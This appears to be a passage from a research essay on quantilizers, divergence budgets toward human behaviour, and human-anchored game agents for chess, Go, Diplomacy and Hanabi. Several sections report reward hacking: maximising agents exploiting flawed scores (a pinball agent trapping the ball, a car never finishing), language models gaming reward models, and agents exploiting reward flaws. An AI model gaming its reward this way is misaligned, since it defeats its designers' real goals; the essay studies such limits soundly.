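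| Video Pinball | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Points | 380 |

Carey and a student volunteer produced the Hopper episodes in about four hours of play, and the pinball games came from a public dataset. For each q between 0.5 and 0.01, Carey ranked the human episodes by the flawed score, kept the top fraction q and trained a network to imitate them. Carey compared these networks with one trained to imitate all the episodes and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the flawed score.

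The maximisers did badly on the true objective in all three environments. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without crossing the finish line, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball where it could bounce forever. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in every environment. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat the clone, which only imitates, but those with larger q did not do substantially better than the clone. In the other two environments, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the clone. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is true when the baseline is a maximiser but usually not when it is imitation.

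Pinball should have been the best case, since it is the only one of the three games where the hidden part is purely a penalty and Taylor's guarantee applies. Yet lowering q in Pinball did not clearly raise even the flawed score. A likely reason is that there was little data, since the top 1% of 380 games is about four games. The agents were also only approximate quantilizers, because Carey selected whole episodes but each network then chose its actions one step at a time. The guarantee does not cover errors in what a network learns.

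### Objections and replies

The bound on harm is worth little if human behaviour is itself very harmful. MIRI acknowledges this problem for settings where ordinary actions tend to have extremely good or bad outcomes. Suppose one human plan in 1,000 does 1,000 units of hidden harm and another does 1,000 units of hidden good, so that the average effect of human plans is zero. If the harmful plan scores in the top tenth and the beneficial one doesn't, a 0.1-quantilizer takes the first in 1% of cases and never takes the second, an average loss of 10 units. Taylor suggests specifying a restricted domain in which the quantilizer must have low impact, and bounding the harm only there. That seems plausible for a board game, where moves have little effect outside the game, but much less so for an agent that trades stocks or does research.

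A good outcome may also require something too rare in the human data. If people succeed with probability p, a quantilizer succeeds with probability at most p/q. To succeed reliably at something people manage once in a million attempts, it needs a q of about one in a million, which also raises the bound on cost a millionfold. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about quantilizing a model trained on human text, concludes that any gain in power over the model brings an equal loss of safety. A smaller q also requires more computation, since a program needs about 1/q samples to find one in the top fraction.

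One commenter on the post replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that don't start from human behaviour, not safer than the imitation itself. Another suggests feeding an agent's selected outputs back into the model so that its typical output gradually improves. But if each round keeps only the top tenth, after five rounds an output can be up to 100,000 times as likely as it was under the original human behaviour, and the agent is no longer close to that behaviour.

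Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues against quantilizers because it expects them to lose too much performance for the safety they add. They restrict planning everywhere, whether or not the score is flawed. A theoretical paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), is more favourable to limited optimisation in general. It proves, in a simplified model, that a sufficiently capable maximiser of an imperfect score brings about catastrophe, while an agent held loosely to a base distribution can still improve on present performance. A designer who wants to keep an agent at human level would intend some of the performance loss. For example, they would want a one-in-a-million combination to stay rare, and a 0.1-quantilizer shows it in at most one episode in 100,000.

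Harmful actions may also be concentrated in the top fraction. Suppose 1% of human actions exploit a flaw in the score, and these score highest. A 0.1-quantilizer then exploits the flaw in one decision out of ten, and a 0.01-quantilizer in every decision. Both rates are within the bound. The designer could also discard the highest-scoring actions and sample from, say, the 85th to the 95th percentile, but this helps only if the designer knows where the errors begin.

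Recent experiments on language models give some idea of how common this is. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 13 reward models (models trained to score outputs) on five tasks with checkable answers. For each question, they compared the four highest-scoring of 32 language model answers with the average of all 32. The difference is in effect the gain from a quantilizer with q = 1/8. The top eighth was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all in programming. In four of those six, taking the best-scoring of 32 answers lowered correctness by 6 to 17 percentage points compared with drawing fewer answers. The base distribution was a language model's, so the result is only weak evidence of how often the best-scoring human actions are bad.

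Passing a test at one value of q also doesn't show that a smaller value is safe. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of outputs has almost no effect on best-of-n until n approaches 1/δ, so a flaw in the top thousandth would hardly show in a test with n = 10. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing n by estimating where true quality stops rising, but this method needs outputs whose true quality is known.

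A scoring flaw can also affect common behaviour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a case with five possible outputs, where the largest scoring error is on an already common one. Sampling from the base distribution earns an average true reward of 0.31. A method that could shift the probabilities only within fixed bounds still lowered this to 0.04, while raising the flawed score to 0.87. A quantilizer's guarantee offers little protection here, because the common output already makes the base distribution's expected cost high, and a small increase in that output's probability can do a lot of damage.

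## If human behaviour were known exactly, would closeness to it limit combinations of traits?

Suppose a designer knows the human policy h exactly and uses it as the anchor, so that τ = h. No real designer knows h exactly, and errors in a learned anchor cause additional problems, but this case shows the most that closeness to human behaviour could achieve. Closeness to h would limit every combination of traits, including those nobody thought to list. Combinations that are impossible for people would stay impossible for the agent, but very rare ones could still become common.

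### From a KL budget to a probability

Let E be a set of trajectories, such as all the games in which a player is both very fast and very accurate. People produce a trajectory in E with probability p, and the agent does so with probability P. The designer gives the agent a KL budget of B nats, so KL(π‖h) over a whole episode may not exceed B.

The data-processing inequality turns this budget into a limit on P. It states that discarding information never increases the divergence between two distributions. Sorting trajectories into those inside E and those outside it discards everything else about them, so

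P ln( P/p ) + (1 − P) ln( (1 − P)/(1 − p) ) ≤ KL(π‖h) ≤ B

Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*, derive a whole family of limits on probabilities from this one step. To get a simple formula, multiply out the logarithms on the left. The result is P ln(1/p), plus a term that is never negative, minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P. That entropy is at most ln 2, so

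P ≤ ( B + ln 2 ) / ln(1/p)

For a combination that one person in a million shows, ln(1/p) is 13.8. With a budget of 2 nats, the formula gives 2.69/13.8, or 19.5%. Solving the first inequality exactly gives about 18%, so an agent within 2 nats of human behaviour can show a one-in-a-million combination in nearly one episode out of five.

The exact limits for other cases are:

| Human probability p | B = 0.5 | B = 2 | B = 4.6 | B = 10 |
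|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 39% | 75% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 5% | 18% | 38% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 3% | 11% | 25% | 52% |
| 1 in 10^20 | 1% | 5% | 11% | 23% |

In the last row, p is the chance of being at the 1-in-100 level on ten independent traits, yet 2 nats are enough for an agent to show that combination in one episode out of 20. The limit falls slowly as p shrinks because p appears only inside a logarithm. There is no limit once B reaches ln(1/p), which is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million combination.

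An agent can reach these figures exactly by multiplying the probability of every trajectory in E by P/p and scaling down all the others by a common factor. The agent in the fast-and-accurate example used 0.57 nats, but it would have needed only 0.37 if it had stayed fast but inaccurate, or accurate but slow, nearly as often as people are.

In that example, the combination had some probability only because the anchor was imperfect. If the anchor were h itself, any agent that showed the combination would have infinite divergence from h. This protection also blocks improvements. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that if a language model never answers a question correctly, training with a KL penalty toward that model leaves its success rate at zero.

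### The same limit for a penalty

Most of the methods described so far use a penalty with weight λ rather than a fixed budget. If each sequence of actions has a certain outcome, the best policy multiplies the human probability of each trajectory by exp(R/λ)/Z, where R is the total reward for the episode. With rewards between 0 and R_max, Z is at least 1, so

P ≤ p exp( R_max/λ )

With R_max = 1 and λ = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the agent shows a one-in-a-million combination in at most 2.2% of episodes. At λ = 0.05 the factor is 485 million, so the formula no longer limits that combination. The limit also weakens if longer episodes offer more reward in total. *SAGE* (2026) proves a similar limit on how far the whole policy can move when people seldom earn any reward.

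The type of reward matters too. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows that the best policy under a KL penalty keeps the anchor's proportions among outputs that earn the same reward. Suppose the agent earns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and people win half their games. The agent wins more often than people do, but each combination makes up the same share of its wins as of theirs. A combination that people show in one game per million therefore appears in at most two of the agent's games per million, however small λ is. This limit fails if the agent also earns more for winning quickly or by a large margin. It also fails if luck or an opponent's choices affect the result, because a player with the rare combination wins more reliably and so has a higher expected reward.

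### Why a limit on ratios is stricter

A quantilizer limits rare combinations much more tightly than a KL budget alone does at the same divergence. When applied to whole trajectories with q = 0.01, it has a KL divergence from h of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and can make any combination at most 1/q = 100 times as likely as it is under h. A one-in-a-million combination can therefore appear in at most one episode in 10,000. An agent with a KL budget of 4.6 nats and no other restriction can show it in 38% of episodes, which is 3,800 times as often.

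KL divergence is an average of log ratios, so it can be low even when a few of the ratios are enormous. The agent with a budget of 2 nats shows the rare combination in 18% of its episodes, where the log ratio is about 12.1. In the other 82%, the agent behaves almost exactly as people do, so the log ratio is about −0.2 and the average over all episodes is 2.

The same distinction arises in copyright. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) seek to limit how often a model reproduces a protected work, compared with a model trained without it. They prove that if the log of the largest probability ratio between the two models is at most B, then the first model's probability P of any event is at most e^B times the second model's probability p. A KL budget gives nearly the same guarantee if the log ratio almost always stays close to its average.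 For example, if an agent's log ratio to human behaviour is always near 2, a combination that humans show once in a million times could appear only about seven times in a million. But an agent that gains a lot from a rare combination has an incentive to concentrate its divergence there.

Even a strict ratio limit may not achieve its designer's goal. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy Vyas and colleagues' condition and still enable people to copy a work verbatim.

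A KL budget also places no general limit on how extreme the rare episodes are. Suppose people's scores exceed any value t (of 1 or more) with probability 1/t². Their average score is 2, and they score above a million once in 10^12 episodes. An agent that does so once in 100,000 episodes adds at least 10 to its average, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the average can be made arbitrarily high with an arbitrarily small divergence whenever the human distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. A 0.01-quantilizer can't raise the average above 200, which is 100 times the human value. A KL budget does limit the average if the distribution is light-tailed, and the problem doesn't arise if the score has a fixed maximum, as in most games.

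### Rényi divergence

KL budgets and ratio limits are two members of one family of measures. The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(π‖h) = 1/(α − 1) × ln Σ π(x)^α h(x)^(1−α)

where the sum runs over all trajectories x. As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. As α approaches infinity, it becomes the log of the largest probability ratio. In between, higher orders give more weight to the trajectories whose probability the agent has raised most.

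Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove that the divergence never falls as the order rises, so the same budget is stricter at a higher order. They also prove that the divergence, where finite, is constant across orders only if one distribution is the other restricted to some set. An ideal quantilizer is human behaviour restricted to its top fraction q, so its divergence is ln(1/q) at every order. A quantilizer that meets the budget at one order therefore meets it at every order, whereas a policy that raises the probability of some trajectories more than others has a higher divergence at higher orders.

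The data-processing inequality holds at every order. For α above 1, it gives

P ≤ ( p e^B )^( (α−1)/α )

The table shows how often an agent with a budget of 4.6 nats can show a one-in-a-million combination.

| Order of the divergence | Highest possible P |
|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 38% |
| 1.5 | 4% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.06% |
| Infinity (largest ratio) | 0.01% |

Most of the gain comes from moving slightly above order 1. The order-2 divergence is a transformation of the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative changes in probability. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) compares KL and chi-squared budgets for a single rare action that people take with probability p. As p falls, the highest probability the agent can give the action shrinks in proportion to 1/ln(1/p) under a fixed KL budget, and to the square root of p under a fixed chi-squared budget. If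 a combination becomes 1,000 times rarer among people, falling from one in a million to one in a billion, the agent's limit falls only from 18% to 11% under a KL budget of 2 nats, but about 32-fold under a fixed chi-squared budget.

Designers can impose a chi-squared limit without computing it by training an agent to imitate only the successful episodes in a dataset. Russo proves that this agent improves as much as possible within a limit whose size depends on the data. That limit can be very small. In one of Russo's examples, people choose each of two options half the time, and the options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. An agent that imitates the successes chooses the better option 50.5% of the time, which closes 1% of the gap between the human rate and always choosing it.

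The forum post *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* proposes penalising Rényi divergence and letting the designer choose its order. At infinite order the agent is a quantilizer, and at lower orders it can use larger probability ratios to get a higher score.

The penalty cannot distinguish a good departure from a bad one, whatever order is chosen. As *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out for language models, the KL penalty depends on the policy and the anchor but not on which answers are correct. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested how much this matters in four small simulated worlds, with a safe policy as the anchor. The researchers trained one agent that exploited a flaw in the reward and another that pursued the true goal, then looked for a penalty weight that would rank the second agent above both the exploiter and the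 anchor. They compared the agents' occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each pair of situation and action.

With one type of agent, a suitable weight existed in every run of one world and in no run of the other three, whether the penalty used KL or chi-squared divergence. With another type, one existed in 0% to 60% of runs. A designer therefore can't rely on the penalty to select safe improvement beyond human level.

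### Total variation distance

Some measures of closeness do not limit rare combinations. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the designer limits it to 0.1, the agent may raise the probability of any combination by up to 10 percentage points, even one that no person could show.

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that when a reward-maximising agent must stay within a set total variation distance of human behaviour, the only actions it takes more often than people do are those that maximise reward. Suppose the agent had raised the probability of some other action. It could move a little of that extra probability to a reward-maximising action, which would increase the expected reward without increasing the distance from human behaviour, so the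 original policy was not optimal. This holds even when the distance is measured from a perfect copy of human behaviour.

The argument fails for KL divergence, because the increase in divergence from giving an action extra probability depends on how rare the action is among people. A limit of B on KL divergence also limits total variation distance to at most √(B/2), but a limit on total variation distance does not limit KL divergence.

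### The budget for a whole episode

All of these limits depend on the divergence over a whole episode, while many training methods control the divergence at each decision. The chain rule connects the two. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each response. The environment responds to the same action in the same way whoever takes it, so its probabilities cancel in the ratio of agent to human. What remains is a product with one factor per decision, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

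KL over the episode = expected sum of the KL divergences at each decision

The expectation is over the situations the agent itself reaches. Researchers often combine the chain rule with the data-processing inequality in this way. *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (2026), for example, uses both to prove how often an algorithm that repeatedly chooses between options must do badly over a whole run.

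A small divergence per decision can add up to a large one over an episode. If people pick the better of two options half the time, a divergence of 0.05 nats per decision allows an agent to pick it 66% of the time. Over 400 decisions the total is 20 nats, well above the 13.8 needed to make a one-in-a-million pattern certain. If the 400 choices are independent, the agent picks the better option about 263 times on average. A person averages 200 and would reach 263 in fewer than one episode in a billion.

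Suppose a pattern appears in one in a million human episodes. To keep its probability at or below 18% over 400 decisions, the designer can allow an average of at most 0.005 nats of divergence from human behaviour per decision. The agent then picks the better option 55% of the time, or about 220 times in 400, which a person does in roughly one episode out of 40. Closeness to human behaviour therefore limits how traits combine, but how strictly depends on the total divergence allowed over the episode, so the same limit per decision can be tight in a short game and have almost no effect in a long one.

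Cohen and colleagues note that an agent can behave exactly as people do for a while, using none of its budget for departing from human behaviour, and then use the whole budget later. A cap on the departure at each decision would prevent this, but it would not replace a limit on the total.

Cohen and colleagues trained a language model by reinforcement learning with a total limit built in. They first tried the usual constant penalty on each token. Once the model had found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and when they raised the penalty enough to restrain it, the model never began to improve. They then designed a network that takes the remaining budget as an input and sets the fraction of it to use on the next token. After each token, the program subtracts from the budget the log ratio of the token's probability under the model to its probability under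 the anchor.

Cohen and colleagues let the model diverge from the anchor by 10 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens in some experiments and by 20 in others. Ten nats is an average of only about 0.04 per token, but it is enough for the model to always produce a pattern that the anchor produces once in 22,000 conversations. Twenty nats is enough for a pattern that the anchor produces once in 485 million. They advise developers to count the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

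### What the comparison leaves out

A limit on divergence applies only to the behaviour that the designer compares. Cohen and colleagues measure divergence by comparing action probabilities after the same history of actions and observations. Any trait that doesn't change those probabilities is not limited, even when the human policy is known exactly.

For example, if the records give the order of a player's moves but not their timing, an agent that makes the same moves in a hundredth of the time has zero divergence. The records may also omit how an agent reaches its answer. The forum post on Rényi divergence describes a program that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a person would. If the designer compares only completed grids, a program that tries millions of possibilities a second can match the human distribution perfectly.

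The divergence can also fail to detect better perception. Suppose people buy a certain share on half of all days, and the designer's records don't include each day's news. An agent that reads everything published overnight and buys only when the price is about to rise may also buy on half of all days, in which case its divergence on these records is zero. The designer can detect the difference by computing the divergence at each decision, after the agent has read the news. If people with the same news would still buy half the time, each choice the agent makes with certainty adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the divergence.

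Memory is harder to limit because it may carry over from one episode to the next. Within a single game, an agent that remembers more than a person could will usually play differently, which adds to the divergence. But if an agent keeps perfect notes on thousands of earlier games, and the designer compares each new game separately with games by people who had good notes, each game can look human even though no person could have accumulated the knowledge behind all of them.

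A policy doesn't specify how many hours it runs or how many copies of it run. If a company runs 10,000 copies of a perfect imitation of a human programmer, with zero divergence, around the clock, they do as much work in a week as 42,000 people who each work 40 hours. No single person could achieve that, even though each action is one that a person would have taken. Copies also make rare combinations of traits more likely to appear. A 0.01-quantilizer shows a one-in-a-million combination at most once in 10,000 episodes on average, so 10,000 copies running one episode each could show it about once.

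Copies of an agent can also act together in ways that people don't. Suppose each of 1,000 traders sells everything on 1% of days, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them sell on a given day is 1 in 10^2000. If 1,000 copies share the same random numbers, they can all sell on the same 1% of days, while each copy matches the human policy exactly. Separate limits on each copy fail here for the same reason that separate limits on speed and accuracy did.

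In principle, a designer could treat all the copies and all their working time as one long episode and compare it with what a group of people would do. By the chain rule, the budgets for separate episodes add up, so 10,000 episodes at 2 nats each total 20,000 nats. Keeping the total at 2 nats would leave only 0.0002 nats for each episode. The designer would also need to know how 10,000 people behave when working on the same task, which records of individuals can't provide.

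## How strong and how human-like were the agents built this way for Diplomacy, Hanabi, chess and Go?

Between 2021 and 2022, researchers at Meta AI and their collaborators built agents for all four games that were kept close to policies cloned from human play. In each game, an agent could become much stronger than the cloned policy while predicting human moves about as well or slightly better. In Diplomacy and Hanabi, the strongest agents predicted human moves less well than the cloned policy did, but still far better than agents that weren't kept close to one.

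The researchers mainly measured how human-like the agents were by top-1 accuracy, which is how often an agent's most likely action matches the one a person took in a recorded game. Even a perfect model of people would score well below 100%, because different people choose different actions in the same situation.

### Chess and Go

A model trained to imitate strong players usually plays worse than they do. The Maia chess networks are an example. Each was trained on about 10 million games from the website Lichess between players in one rating band. Maia1900 was trained on games between players rated 1900 to 1999, but according to Jacob and colleagues, it plays hundreds of rating points below them in all but the fastest games. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91%.

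They added a tree search of 50 simulations per move, with the clone as the prior. For Go, they trained their own clone on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on games from the following two years. A smaller value of the search constant c lets the program depart further from the clone. At each setting the program played 1,000 games against the clone, with a draw counting as half a win.

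| | Chess: accuracy | Chess: score against clone | Go: accuracy | Go: score against clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 53.2% | 50% | 57.8% | 50% |
| c = 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| c = 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| c = 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| c = 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| c = 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

As c falls to 2, the program becomes both more accurate and stronger. Below 2, it keeps getting stronger but becomes less accurate, though at c = 1 it still predicts people better than the clone does. At c = 2, the most human-like setting in the table, the program scores 88% against the clone, which corresponds to a lead of about 350 rating points.

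That does not show that the program is superhuman. Maia1900 started hundreds of rating points below the players whose games it learned from, so the search may only have raised it to roughly their level. Jacob and colleagues did not test the program against people.

Search probably improves prediction because strong players calculate ahead, which a clone does poorly. The best setting added 0.2 percentage points of accuracy for players rated around 1100, 0.5 for those around 1500 and 1.1 for those around 1900. For players rated around 1900, the gain was 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 in games that started with 15 minutes and added 15 seconds per move.

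Search without a human anchor produces play that is less like that of humans. Jacob and colleagues also tested KataGo, a Go program that learns from self-play. Its versions ranged from strong amateur to superhuman level, but they predicted only 35% to 43% of professional moves.

### Later chess and Go programs

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, came closer to directly matching human strength. Their program, Allie, learned entirely from 91 million human games. It predicts the next move, how long a person would think about it and when a person would resign. It searches more in positions where it predicts a person would think longer, averaging 50 simulations. The network also takes both players' ratings as inputs, so it can aim to play at its opponent's level.

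Allie and a few comparison programs played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The version of Allie with adaptive search had an average skill gap of 49 points against players rated 1000 to 2600. It was almost evenly matched with opponents rated 2500, who are in the top 0.4% on the site.

Allie therefore stayed near human level across a wide range. The rating input and the amount of search mostly determined its level, rather than its accuracy at predicting moves. The version without search matched its opponents' strength much less well, although it predicted moves almost as accurately (55.7%, against 55.9% with search).

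Improving the clone can raise accuracy more than adding search did. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.1% accuracy on the same test positions for Maia-3, which does no search and has less than a quarter of Allie's parameters.

Calculation still helps to predict the moves of the very best players, though. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) left a smaller version of Maia-3 unchanged and trained a second network to adjust its predictions using evaluations from Stockfish, a superhuman chess engine. This raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% for players rated above 3000 in blitz (fast chess), but the improvement was tiny for players rated between 2500 and 2800. Evidence from the engine's search helped most in positions where the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a tactical mistake that the person avoided. In Go, search evidence improved predictions for professionals but not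 for amateurs. The improvement was about the same for professional games from 2014–15, before most professionals studied with strong AI, as for those from 2025.

Carlson's results measure how well models predict human moves, not how well they play. They imply that near the top of human play, information from a superhuman engine makes a model more human-like. Prediction accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect that a program has begun to calculate better than people.

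Records of human games can also include games played by machines. Accounts that Lichess labels as bots or has flagged for breaking its rules supplied 76% to 98% of the data for players rated above 3000 before Carlson removed them. A clone trained on those games would mostly have imitated non-human play, and it would have scored higher for doing so if it was tested on them too.

### Diplomacy

Unlike chess and Go players, Diplomacy players usually need help from others to win, so an agent that others can't understand may do badly however well it calculates. Jacob and colleagues tested piKL-hedge in the version of Diplomacy without messages, where players can signal their intentions only through moves. They measured accuracy in predicting the orders to individual units in 226 human games. To measure strength, they had one copy of the agent play against six copies of the clone in 700 games.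 Seven equally strong players would average 14.3% each.

| Penalty weight | Average score against six clones |
|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 21.1% |
| λ = 0.01 | 44.2% |
| λ = 0.001 | 52.7% |
| λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| λ = 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| No penalty (ordinary hedge) | 46.5% |

At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times an equal share, according to Jacob and colleagues. At λ = 0.001, it scored higher than search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately.

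The agent that matched the clone's accuracy scored less than half as much as the agent at λ = 0.001. Staying close to human play therefore limited the agents' strength in Diplomacy, but they could still be stronger than the clone, and a designer could loosen the limit by lowering λ.

A small penalty probably helped because it also made the simulated opponents more human-like, so they matched the real opponents better when those were clones. The advantage was smaller in a mixed group of eight agents, only some of them human-like, where the agent at λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9% and the best agent without a penalty averaged 31.3%.

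Agents trained by self-play moved much further from human play. DORA, which learned without human data, predicted 29.1% of human orders. A related agent, whose training limited how far it moved from human play, predicted 37.8%.

### Diplodocus and Cicero

Jacob and colleagues used the penalty only during search. Bakhtin and colleagues also used it in Diplodocus's self-play training, where a network learned to estimate how well each player is doing. The human anchor stays fixed, so the network learns to value positions as if play will continue in a roughly human way, but with fewer blunders than the clone makes.

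In training, the simulated players in Diplodocus-High drew λ from 0.01 and 0.1, and those in Diplodocus-Low drew it from 0.0001 and 0.1. The two versions used the same search settings in actual games.

Bakhtin and colleagues ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, all anonymous. The people knew that one player was an agent but not which. They were paid by the hour rather than by result, to discourage collusion. Four agents played 50 games each: the two versions of Diplodocus, DORA and BRBot. BRBot had learned to score as highly as possible against models that imitate human players, with no penalty for departing from human play itself.

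| Player | Average score | Rank among 43 who played at least five games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Best-ranked person (13 games) | 25% ± 6% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The rank comes from a rating that adjusts for the strength of opponents and for the starting country. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

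DORA's result shows most clearly what the anchor contributed. DORA had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in games with six human players it scored slightly less than an equal share. In a game that depends on cooperation, playing like a human can make an agent stronger rather than limit it. BRBot got part of this benefit by using a model of human players, without being kept close to human play itself.

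Three Diplomacy experts also judged the four agents, reading seven games by each without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a Diplodocus version as the strongest agent and a Diplodocus version as the most human-like, though they disagreed about which. One expert wrote that Diplodocus-Low felt "stronger than a human in certain ways while still being very human-like", and noticed that it made moves that were stronger than a person's and that a person would not be expected to make. Another expert thought Diplodocus-Low was very weak.

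The first expert describes an agent that seems human overall but sometimes plays better than any person would, which is what a limit on combinations is meant to prevent. This is only one person's impression of seven games, and Bakhtin and colleagues' measurements can't confirm or refute it. They report that Diplodocus-High's accuracy stayed high throughout training, but they measured the predictions the network makes before the search that chooses its moves. That search can move far from the anchor because its λ is very low.

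Cicero, which Meta published in *Science* in 2022, extended this approach to the full game, in which players negotiate in writing. A language model wrote the messages, and a version of piKL predicted the other players' moves and planned Cicero's own. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game, which is strong but still within the human range.

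### Hanabi

Hanabi is a fully cooperative card game. In the two-player version, each player sees the partner's cards but not their own, and the pair must play cards in the right order while giving each other a limited number of hints. The highest score is 25, and a pair that makes three wrong plays scores zero. Experienced players rely on conventions about what a hint means, so a partner who ignores them can ruin a game.

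Jacob and colleagues cloned a policy from about 236,000 games on the website BoardGameArena, where pairs averaged 15.9 points. They then added a search with a KL penalty for diverging from the clone. In the table, both partners are copies of the same agent. The values of λ are larger than in Diplomacy because the scores are larger.

| | Accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 63.6% | 8.8 |
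| λ = 10 | about 64% | 15.2 |
| λ = 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| λ = 1 | 60.2% | 22.6 |
| λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| No penalty | 25.3% | 20.2 |

The clone scores so low partly because it samples its actions, and a single unlikely action can waste a life. If it always takes its most likely action, it averages 19.7. Search at λ = 10 prevents many of these blunders and brings the score close to the human average, with no loss of accuracy.

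The next row, λ = 2, matters more for limiting ability because it shows that an agent can go from average to much better play with little loss of accuracy. Its accuracy is only 1.2 percentage points below the clone's, but its average score is nearly six points above that of the people whose games the clone learned from. This is not superhuman, since expert pairs can score higher still.

Removing the penalty lowered the score as well as the accuracy. Each partner's search assumes that the other plays like the clone, so both forecasts are wrong when the partners play very differently from it.

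#### piKL3

Another way to build a good partner is to train it by reinforcement learning alongside a fixed clone. The trained agent is called a best response because it learns whatever scores highest with that clone. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains why this can go wrong with real people. The clone has learned from human records how people respond to human conventions. If its partner does something that no person does, those records contain no suitable response, and the clone reacts more or less arbitrarily. Training can therefore discover strange actions that happen to make the clone play better but would only confuse a real partner.

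In a test by Hu and colleagues, an ordinary best-response agent averaged 23.2 points with the clone, while two copies of the clone averaged only 19.7. They took the higher score as a sign that the agent had overfitted to the clone's flaws.

Their alternative, piKL3, has three steps:

1. **A better model of people.** Two simulated players use regularised search anchored to the human clone, each with a randomly drawn λ, to represent different levels of skill. A new network learns to imitate 250,000 of their games.
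2. **A regularised best response.** A second network learns to play well with the first. In choosing an action, it adds λ times the log of the action's probability under the human clone to the action's estimated value. With λ = 0.1, this mostly decides between actions of similar value.
3. **Search during play.** The agent looks ahead before each action, to catch serious mistakes when a human partner does something unfamiliar. A fairly strong penalty (λ = 2) keeps the search close to the policy from step 2.

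The anchor in the last step is the trained best response rather than the human clone, so the penalty during play keeps the agent close to a policy that training allowed to depart from human behaviour.

#### Two experiments with human partners

In the first experiment, 56 people of varying skill each played one game with piKL3, one with the ordinary best response and one with a human expert, in random order. The experts had all played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Nobody knew who their partner was. To hide the agents' identities, Hu and colleagues made the agents wait before acting, and wait longer when the choice was less clear. Human-like timing needed this separate rule because the penalty applies only to which action the agent takes.

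| Participants, by their own rating | With a human expert | With ordinary best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Experts (14) | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

On average, piKL3 scored 2.6 points more than the human experts. If the games are treated as independent, this is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be chance. The agents' advantage came from games with less skilled partners. Two human experts playing together averaged about four points more than an expert paired with piKL3, probably because expert players share a few well-known sets of conventions. The clone's training data came from a site that many experts don't use.

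In the second experiment, experts alternated between piKL3 and the ordinary best response for up to 20 games, knowing which one they were playing with. They averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and 21.2 with the ordinary best response, and reached a perfect 25 in 32% and 23% of games respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.097 and p = 0.058). Hu and colleagues could not run enough games to test the three steps separately, so it is unclear how much of any gain came from staying close to human play.

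### What predicting moves leaves unmeasured

Top-1 accuracy considers only a program's most likely move, so it can miss superhuman moves. Suppose a chess program copies people perfectly in 98% of its choices and plays a brilliant move that no person would find in the other 2%. In almost every position, its most likely move is the same as that of a program that only copies people, so its accuracy is hardly different. But in a game of 40 moves, it has a 55% chance of playing at least one brilliant move.

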